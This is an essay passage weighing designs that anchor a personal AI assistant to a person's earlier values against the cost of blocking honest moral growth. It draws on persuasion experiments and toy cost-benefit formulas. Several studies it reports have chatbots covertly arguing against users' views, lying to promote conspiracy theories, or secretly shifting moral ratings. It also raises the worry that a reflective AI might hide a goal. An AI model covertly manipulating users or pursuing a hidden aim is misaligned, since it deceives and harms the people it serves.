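A temporary anchor lasts until a particular danger is over. Paul Christiano's hope of postponing moral deliberation suggests one. He expects AI to bring very rapid technological change, during which people and AIs compete for money and power. He would like to separate this competition from deliberation, by which he means working out what we want and learning from one another. People's AIs would compete on their behalf and keep them safe, while people took as long as they needed to decide how to use what they had.

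Christiano suggests that, in the meantime, a person could tell her AI not to treat untrusted messages as evidence about what is good. The AI would use her existing values for decisions that couldn't wait, and otherwise preserve her resources and her ability to choose later. If she changed her mind during the dangerous period, the AI would not act on the change until the period was over, so in principle this only delays her moral growth.

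The American War of Independence is such a period for the planter. Suppose he sets his anchor in 1775 to last until peace, because he expects both sides to flood Maryland with propaganda. In 1780 the AI leaves the estate unchanged, and after the peace treaty of 1783 it follows his wishes at that time. But if he is still under the dealer's influence then, the AI sells the 30 people. The anchor helps only if the influence fades or somebody exposes it before the war ends.

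Few dangers have a clear end. An anchor that expires on a set date may lapse while the danger continues. If somebody has to declare the danger over, anyone who has already captured the person's values will want an early declaration, while anyone who benefits from her old values will want a late one.

Christiano doubts that everyone would postpone these discussions. People might keep arguing about morality online and tell their AIs not to protect them from manipulation there. This worries him more than whether communities could trust one another again afterwards, though he sees that as a problem too. If two groups separate to think things through, either may decide to deceive the other while they are apart, and neither can easily check whether the other has.

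Wei Dai worries that the freeze could last. People might ask their AIs to keep their values from drifting when they can't tell drift from philosophical progress. A person who has avoided unfamiliar arguments for decades may see no reason to start listening. Dai also suspects people reason well partly because of competition. Today's standards of reasoning spread largely through conquest, or because societies adopted them to keep up with rivals. Without that pressure, he thinks, the standards might drift like fashions in clothing.

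Christiano replies that he sees little evidence of lasting decline of this kind, though he agrees that competition does some good. Dai guesses that we will lose more than half of the future's potential value to failures of deliberation, and Christiano guesses about a fifth. Neither figure is based on data. Christiano thinks about half of the loss he predicts will come from mistakes that the wisest people alive could avoid, mainly because people will be able to lock in a bad view. He is therefore inclined to restrict some of the binding commitments that AI will make possible. Such a restriction could allow the planter's anchor, which ends with the war, but forbid the woman from setting a lifelong one at 30.

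### Learning the direction of change from history

The designs discussed so far take their guidance from one person's past, present or possible selves. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked to history instead. They wanted AI to learn how moral views develop, so that it could keep up with moral progress or even anticipate it.

Researchers collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022, including books, legal documents and newspapers. They trained 18 language models, a smaller and a larger one for each of nine centuries, to stand in for the people of the time. They compared the models' values using 5,104 questions about 19 aspects of morality and outlook.

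The paper sets three tasks, each of which moves forward one century at a time. In the first, an AI has to keep up with the values of a model that stands in for people of the current century. In the second, the AI sees preferences only up to the current century and scores higher the closer it comes to the values of later centuries. In the third, the model that stands in for people also learns from the AI's answers, and the score depends on how close that model comes to later values.

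Some of the tested methods retrained the AI on each new century's preferences. Others projected the recent trend forward and trained the AI on the projection. On the second task, which was designed to reward prediction, a method that only followed current preferences scored highest, at 31.7, while the best forecasting method scored 31.3. On the third task, a more complex forecasting method scored 39.0, compared with 36.7 for a method that followed current preferences using the same training technique.

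Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory and far from conclusive. They also found that their models reflected historical trends in values only to a limited extent, so a good score may be weak evidence about real history. More than 99% of the documents were in English. The models were built on Llama 3, which is far weaker than current models, so a new attempt might represent past centuries better.

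The scoring counts closeness to later values as progress, a problem that more capable models wouldn't solve. Qiu and colleagues call their approach neutral because they don't choose a direction in advance, but treating later values as better assumes that moral change is progress rather than drift. Steps of a century are also too long to show a reversal like Nazism, which held power in Germany for twelve years.

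In 1780, the planter's AI would have had to choose which trend to project. The Atlantic slave trade had grown enormously over the previous century, while published attacks on it had only recently become common. The AI might have predicted more slavery if it looked at what people did, or abolition if it looked at the newest pamphlets.

Forecasting can also magnify manipulation. Suppose a campaign of fake articles raises apparent support for some view from 40% to 50%. An AI that extrapolates the trend would predict 60%, doubling the campaign's effect. An AI that acts on its forecast of public opinion may also override a person whose own view hasn't changed.

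Later research has paid more attention to how AI affects the way people's values change. In simulations for *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu and colleagues found that opinions became less varied before the group became locked in, so a loss of variety might be an early warning. The two 2026 papers, on gradual anchors and on regulating AI's influence over preferences, address how AI should respond as people change, without trying to predict the course of history.

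### The planter's two instructions

The table shows what each design would have done in 1780, assuming that the planter's AI did not itself cause his change of mind.

| What the AI follows | Frees the 30 people? | Sells them to the dealer? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed anchor to 1775 | No | No |
| The preferences he would have had without the AI | Yes | Yes |
| His current preferences, with no influence on how they develop | Only if helping would not alter his later views | Only if helping would not alter his later views |
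| Agreement of every possible self | No | No |
| His 1775 wishes about how he should change | Yes, if they let a Quaker's arguments count | No, if it knows what the dealer did |
| His current preferences, after a year's wait | In 1781, if he still wants to | In 1781, if he still wants to |
| Anchor to 1775 until the war ends | In 1783, if he still wants to | In 1783, if he still wants to |
| A forecast of moral change | Only if it predicts abolition | Possibly, if it predicts more slavery |
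| No anchor | Yes | Yes |

A designer could combine two of these. The AI could wait a year before any step that is hard to undo, and use the time to find out how the planter came to his decision. It could then apply the rule he set in 1775. In a year, it might discover that the dealer had paid the planter's friend. Waiting would not help if the planter's rule was bad, and the 30 people would spend that year in slavery even if the AI found nothing wrong.

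## The cost of freezing compared with the cost of capture

A rule that protects a person from manipulation will usually also block some honest changes of mind. Whether the rule is worth using depends on how likely manipulated and honest changes are, and how much is at stake in each. Experiments on AI persuasion give some idea of the danger of manipulation, although they test much shorter and milder influence than fifteen years of pressure from a skilled persuader.

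### AI against professional persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a person or an AI model, such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, without saying which. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

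| Persuader | Average shift, in points, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. Even so, AI remained about four points ahead. Of the participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to people, depending on the group.

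AI seems to have won by supplying more information. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. AI limited to roughly the debaters' length and speed only tied with the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Participants were very bad at noticing when a persuader was making things up.

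In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, while talking to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity raised it by 6.6 pence.

Most of these effects did not last. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 participants rated the policies again. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. When participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much the participants gave.

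In research on American voters reported in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, a chatbot that supported Donald Trump moved Kamala Harris's voters almost four points towards him, and one that supported Harris moved Trump's voters about 2.3 points towards her. These effects had also weakened a month later, but were still present. The conversations made people feel somewhat warmer towards the other candidate but seldom changed how they planned to vote.

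### Persuasion outside the laboratory

People in these experiments agreed to spend several minutes discussing a chosen topic, but a manipulator usually has to work without that agreement. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, came closer to that situation by giving 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

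Eight weeks of covert argument moved people's attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts equal 1 and 21 percentage points. The three researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger AI persuasion poses to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into a debate.

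The smaller figure allows a rough estimate of a persuader's effect over fifteen years, or about 98 periods of eight weeks. Suppose the persuader gains one point in each period, and six-sevenths of every gain fades, as in the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues. If the remaining seventh is permanent, the total after fifteen years is about 14 points. If it keeps fading at the same rate, the effect levels off at between 3 and 4 points. So out of 100 people who would otherwise have disagreed with the persuader about the policy, between 3 and 14 might end up agreeing. This assumes that the persuader never becomes more persuasive and never raises the topic directly.

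There is also little sign so far that AI has swayed many people in politics. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Karthik Tadepalli, 2026) examines the American midterm elections. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side, but polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. When one campaign used chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% replied. The polling evidence is weak because many other things affect an election, but the low response rate illustrates how hard it is to get people to listen at all.

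Linch (2026) reaches a similar judgement in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*. Linch rates current AI between an average person and an average professional at persuasion, defined broadly to include changing people's preferences and building relationships with them. In making that estimate, Linch gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments.

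A personal AI agent would not face the same obstacle as a campaign chatbot, because its user already talks to it every day. It may also choose what she reads. Tadepalli's survey excludes this kind of influence, giving the example of an AI that controls a platform's recommendations. The evidence is therefore more reassuring about strangers who try to persuade her than about a company or hacker who gains control of her assistant.

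### From a changed opinion to captured values

Moving someone's view of a policy by 13 points is much less than capturing her values. To capture them, an influence must also bypass her judgement and change what she cares about, and the change must last long enough for her AI to act on it.

Much of AI's measured influence may work through people's judgement rather than bypass it. Felix Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, notes that persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested why conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories. An AI that provided relevant facts and counterarguments without being told to persuade still reduced belief by 11.6 points. Telling participants that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference. Only forbidding the AI to use evidence or reasoned argument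 clearly weakened the effect.

But a person who uses their judgement and responds to evidence can still be misled if the evidence is false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Some talked to an AI that argued against the theory, and others to one that argued for it and was allowed to lie. Both AIs changed people's beliefs substantially. Participants trusted AI more after it had promoted the theory than after it had debunked it.

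The experiment that comes closest to measuring a change in values is much smaller. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly. Participants then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot that secretly tried to change their ratings, and others with a neutral one. When the chatbot argued for a stricter view, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. Participants found the manipulative chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one.

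The chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, but extreme ratings tend to move in those directions anyway when people answer a second time. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that ruled this out as the explanation, but the study needs repeating with more people. After two weeks, the chatbot had no overall effect on how severely participants wanted to punish the acts. Someone who judges nepotism a little less harshly has changed a moral judgement but may still care about fairness as much as before.

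No experiment has shown that an AI can turn a person against her deepest commitments, and ethics committees would be very unlikely to approve such an experiment. Sects and violent movements have done this to recruits, usually by controlling their surroundings for months. An AI might eventually do the same to many more people with less effort.

More persuasive AI might also help people correct their mistakes. In *Persuasion as Market Making*, Damon Binder (2026) argues that the easiest way to persuade someone to act is to find an action that is in her interests and show her why. AI could become superhumanly good at this without manipulating anyone. A fixed anchor would stop the woman's AI from acting on these honest arguments as well as on dishonest ones.

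### A simple comparison with invented numbers

The cost of an anchor can be compared with its benefit in a simple formula. Suppose that over the next fifteen years a woman has a chance g of moral growth and a chance c that somebody captures her values. Let G be the gain if her AI acts on the growth, and C the loss if it acts on the captured values. An AI that follows her current wishes receives the gain and suffers the loss, while an AI with a fixed anchor avoids both. The net benefit of the fixed anchor is therefore

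cC − gG

It pays only if cC is greater than gG.

The numbers that follow are only an illustration, since nobody has measured any of the four quantities. Let g be 0.20, c be 0.02, G be 1 and C be 5. Capture is worse than growth is good in this example, because a manipulator will take as much as he can, whereas growth often corrects a single mistake. The anchor's net benefit is

0.02 × 5 − 0.20 × 1 = −0.10

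The anchor does more harm than good because growth is ten times as likely as capture, but the loss from capture is only five times the gain from growth.

Now suppose the AI has a filter that judges how each change came about. It stops 80% of captures but also wrongly blocks 20% of growth. Its net benefit is

0.8 × 0.10 − 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.04

If capture becomes five times as likely (c = 0.10), the fixed anchor gains 0.30. The table also includes a weaker filter that stops 60% of captures and blocks 40% of growth.

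| Protection | Net benefit if c = 0.02 | Net benefit if c = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed anchor | −0.10 | +0.30 |
| Filter that stops 80% of captures and 20% of growth | +0.04 | +0.36 |
| Filter that stops 60% of captures and 40% of growth | −0.02 | +0.22 |

With the other numbers unchanged, the better filter is the best of these options when c is between 0.01 and 0.16. She would do better with no protection if c is lower, and with a fixed anchor if c is higher. But today's detectors perform poorly even on single conversations, so an AI judging fifteen years of influence might have only the weaker filter. A fixed anchor is better than the weaker filter when c exceeds 0.06.

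The result is also sensitive to g. Surveys suggest that few adults permanently change their answer to any one question, so 0.20 may be too high if the anchor covers only one issue. If g were 0.05, the fixed anchor would gain 0.05 even at the lower rate of capture. But 0.20 may be too low if the anchor covers all of a person's moral views.

Better AI could raise both chances. It might help manipulators, but it might also explain a distant famine or a neighbour's point of view better than any person has. If both chances in the original example doubled, g would be 0.40 and c 0.04, and the fixed anchor would lose 0.20 instead of 0.10. So evidence that AI is becoming more persuasive does not by itself strengthen the case for anchoring. The case becomes stronger if manipulators benefit more than honest advisers.

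The formula assumes that only the AI's behaviour matters. Even with an anchored AI, a woman could still sign a cheque herself if she were captured, or act on her own moral growth. If she could do half as much without the AI, the anchor would prevent only half of the loss and half of the gain, so its net benefit would halve but keep its sign. If manipulators knew about the anchor, it might also discourage them from trying, which would protect the woman's own mind as well as her AI.

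### If someone had already captured her values

So far the comparison has taken for granted that her values were her own on the anchor date. Let k be the chance that somebody had already captured them by then, and r the chance that she would later break free without an anchor. For simplicity, suppose that breaking free is worth C, the full loss from capture. A fixed anchor then has a net benefit of

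(1 − k)(cC − gG) − krC

Take the case that favoured the anchor, with c at 0.10. If k is also 0.10 and r is 0.5, the result is

0.9 × 0.30 − 0.10 × 0.5 × 5 = 0.02

A 10% chance of earlier capture removes almost all the benefit, and a chance of about 11% removes all of it. If the better filter treated recoveries like other honest changes, it would block only a fifth of them, and its benefit would fall only from 0.36 to about 0.27.

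If we assume that capture is common after the anchor date, we can't also assume that it was almost unknown before, unless something changed in between. A woman who fears a kind of manipulation that does not yet exist can reasonably anchor her AI before it arrives. If she sets the anchor after persuaders have been at work for years, she has much less reason to trust the preferences it records. An earlier date would be safer from capture but would also exclude more of her growth.

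### Why a temporary anchor can be cheap

With a permanent anchor, the woman loses the whole benefit of growth, but a temporary one may only delay it. Suppose most of the danger falls in the next five years, and she expects to live another 40. She anchors her AI for those five years, after which it will follow whatever she then wants. If growth would benefit her equally in every remaining year, she loses at most five of the 40 years of benefit, or an eighth of G.

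Now suppose that capture would cause permanent damage. For example, her AI would transfer half her wealth to somebody who would never return it. Let f be the chance that the influence fades, or that someone exposes it, before the anchor expires. The net benefit is at least

f × cC − (1/8) × gG

With the original numbers and f at one half, the temporary anchor gains 0.5 × 0.10 − 0.125 × 0.20 = 0.025. A fixed anchor loses 0.10 with the same chances of growth and capture. The temporary anchor breaks even when a quarter of captures come to light or fade in time.

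The donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues is a small example of the difference, because the AI's effect on giving did not last. If an assistant had held each donation for five months and then asked the donor again, it might have cancelled most of the extra giving. That would have benefited anyone tricked into donating, but Save the Children would have had less money to help other people.

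A single conversation is an easy case because its effect can fade once the persuader leaves. A persuader who keeps talking to the woman could prevent that, which would make f much smaller.

A temporary anchor also causes a large loss if it has to last a long time. At 20 years, the loss would be up to half of gG, or 0.10, which would cancel the whole benefit even if the anchor prevented every capture. The length matters particularly to people who would like humanity to settle its values through a "long reflection" before making permanent choices. Torges (2026), in *How long is the long reflection?*, recalls that the philosopher Will MacAskill suggested 10,000 years in 2018, whereas some people now think weeks or months might be enough with AI's help. Torges doubts this because he thinks AI can greatly speed up learning, but people can only change what they value at a human pace. If he is right,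 an anchor that expired after a few months of intense AI research might end long before its user had absorbed what the research meant for her.

### People who have no say in the anchor

If the woman chooses badly with her own money, she bears most of the loss, but the Maryland planter's anchor mainly affects the 30 people he holds in slavery. Suppose his change of mind is worth 1 to him and 1 to each of them, which is absurdly low. G is then 31, and with g at 0.20, gG is 6.2. If capture would harm only him and C is still 5, cC is at most 5, even if capture is certain, so no probability of capture would justify the anchor.

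The people he enslaves may also need protection from whoever manipulates him. If the slave dealer persuaded him to sell them away from their families, C would have to include their losses too, and an anchor that prevented the sale could be worth having. A violent movement that captures a recruit also endangers people he has never met. An anchor can therefore help or harm third parties, depending on whether the principal's earlier or later values are more dangerous to them.

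Adding up everyone's gains and losses doesn't settle whether the anchor is fair. The planter might reasonably accept a risk of being stuck with his old values in return for protection against the dealer, but the 30 people have not agreed to stay enslaved for the sake of that protection. One response is to let the anchor block new harms to others but not prolong existing ones. The AI would refuse to sell anyone to the dealer, but would free people as soon as the planter asked. Someone would still have to decide what counts as harm, and in 1775 many of the planter's neighbours would have said that freeing the 30 wronged his creditors.

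The victims of a present-day mistake might be equally easy to overlook. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a June 2026 essay for the research group Forethought, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog suggests wild animals as possible victims. They suffer in enormous numbers and count for almost nothing in most human decisions. Conscious computer programs, if they are possible, could one day far outnumber them. Neither group could ask a person to reconsider her anchor, so anybody who thinks these beings matter should use a much larger value for G than the person setting the anchor would.

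### When many people make the same mistake

An anchor that is reasonable for one person may be dangerous when millions of people have one. Suppose the AIs of nine council members vote on their behalf, each anchored to a view that has a 20% chance of being mistaken. The chance that a majority is wrong is about 2% if the mistakes are independent, but 20% if all nine members took the same view from the same upbringing.

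People often share their moral mistakes with those around them. John Newton said that no friend had ever suggested to him that the slave trade was wrong, so his friends' AIs, if also anchored, would not have corrected the mistake. A person who changes his mind can change his own AI's behaviour at once if it isn't anchored, and perhaps persuade others. But anchored AIs might still act on an old prejudice even after most people in a town had come to regret it.

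Capture can also spread through a whole population. MacAskill, a researcher at Forethought, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in February 2026 that people will probably hand more and more of their decisions to AI. A handful of companies currently determine the character of those systems. If one of them subtly pushed all its users in the same direction, AIs that followed their users' current wishes would shift with them, while AIs anchored to preferences from before the push would not. The difference between the two groups might help someone notice the push.

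This is an argument for a mixture of anchor dates, or for anchoring only some people's AIs. A mixture would limit the damage from any single mistake, whether an old prejudice or a new manipulation. But people choosing for themselves might not produce a mixture, because a frightening news story could lead millions of them to set anchors in the same week.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Either error can become permanent. A captured woman could give away money she will never recover. The persuader might also get her to set a new fixed anchor to her captured values, so that her AI would ignore her if she ever broke free. Being able to set a fixed anchor is therefore useful to manipulators as well as to their victims.

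Freezing can be as permanent as capture. If the planter's anchor outlasts the people he enslaved, his AI can never give them back the years they lost. A person who dies before her anchor expires never gets to use what she learned.

There is some evidence that people can recover from misleading AI. After the conversations that promoted conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues gave participants a correction, which reversed the effect. Telling the AI to provide only accurate information also made it much less effective at promoting the theories. But the researchers could still reach these participants. A persuader who controlled what a person read, or who had taught her to distrust everyone else, would try to keep any correction away from her.

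Because nobody knows how common capture will be, being able to change course is also valuable. In the example, raising c from 0.02 to 0.10 turned the fixed anchor from a mistake into a good idea, and we can't rule out either figure on current evidence. A person with a two-year anchor can renew it if manipulation proves common, and has lost little if it proves rare. With an unbreakable anchor, she couldn't act on better evidence when it arrived. A captured person might decline to renew the anchor, but she could ask a trusted friend to share the decision.

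### Those who fear lock-in and those who fear manipulation

MacAskill is among those most worried about locking in present values, though he is concerned with humanity's future rather than one person's assistant. He told Wiblin that we don't know enough about the best possible future to aim directly for it. Making today's best guesses permanent would risk preserving errors we can't yet see. He would prefer to reach what he calls "viatopia", a state from which society can steer itself towards something truly good. He compares this to the American Constitutional Convention, which fixed a process for making decisions and left the outcomes open.

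Bentham's Bulldog goes further, arguing that people should eventually let AI make most high-stakes decisions. These AIs would reflect on moral arguments and sometimes change their values in response. Every past society seems to have made terrible moral mistakes, so it would be suspicious if ours were the first to avoid them. Bentham's Bulldog responds to the idea of permanently fixing current values with "just imagine any past society doing it".

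The essay also guesses that a world that aims at a fair compromise between reasonable moral views would have less than a tenth of the value of the best possible world. A world that nobody steers by any moral view would have less than a tenth of that, or less than 1% of the best possible value. These are one person's guesses, and they depend on disputed views about how much value the future could contain. But anyone who accepts them will think that gG is enormous and that almost any permanent anchor is a disaster.

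People more worried about manipulation can accept all this about past mistakes and still object that keeping values open helps only if they change through something better than persuasion. Paul Christiano worried that some values are easier to spread than others. Wei Dai feared that people might be unable to find the flaw in a clever moral argument. If either is right, a society that leaves all its values open to revision could end up with those of its best persuaders, and may then lock those in instead.

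Bentham's Bulldog partly agrees, and expects human values to drift over long periods towards whatever spreads most efficiently, unless someone makes a strong effort to guide them by moral reflection. The essay gives this as a reason to rely on reflective AIs. Its response to people who fear a future with alien values is that unguided drift would produce one too, and that only a frightening degree of lock-in could prevent it.

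To someone who fears manipulation, this replaces many persuaders with one that nobody can check. Bentham's Bulldog concedes in a later essay, *Can AI do philosophy?*, that answers to philosophical questions are generally unverifiable. If an AI announced that it had reflected and now held surprising new values, people might not be able to tell whether it had discovered something, made a mistake, or followed an aim somebody had hidden in it. The notes to a Forethought podcast episode about handing decisions to AI describe a different danger. If developers select against moral conclusions that seem weird to humans, they could lock in something mediocre while believing that the AI had reflected freely.

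The June essay proposes several safeguards. People should first have strong evidence that the AIs are not secretly pursuing other goals, and should test them on less important decisions. Governments could require AIs from several companies to agree before acting, so that no company could easily promote its own values. If the handover happens early, humans should have a legal way to take back control. Bentham's Bulldog also points out that leaving power with humans is not a neutral or safe default, because humans have locked in harmful institutions for very long periods.

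MacAskill wants to give AI a more limited role. Wiblin suggested to him that many people would find it creepy for an AI to weigh their requests against its own plan to improve them as people. He answered that AI should not promote a particular moral view, but could have broad, uncontroversial aims, such as helping people reflect on their values and consider how their actions affect others. He also wants many people to share power, partly because a ruler without equals hears little of the disagreement that improves people's thinking. Sharing power is close to what critics of AI persuasion want, since a manipulator has less to gain when no single person or system can decide the future.

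The two sides also depend on different assumptions about how easily AI can change people's minds. Bentham's Bulldog expects that if AI advised people to take wild animals' suffering seriously, most would ignore it, which is one reason to let AI decide instead. But if people are that hard to persuade, they are also harder to capture, and there is less for anchors to protect them from. If AI can persuade people easily, a trustworthy AI might get them to care about wild animals without taking the decision away from them. Bentham's Bulldog could answer that people often accept a moral argument and then do nothing about it, as many do after deciding that eating meat is wrong. In the experiments, AI changed many people's stated opinions straight after a conversation, but most of the effect had faded five to ten months later, which is consistent with that reply.
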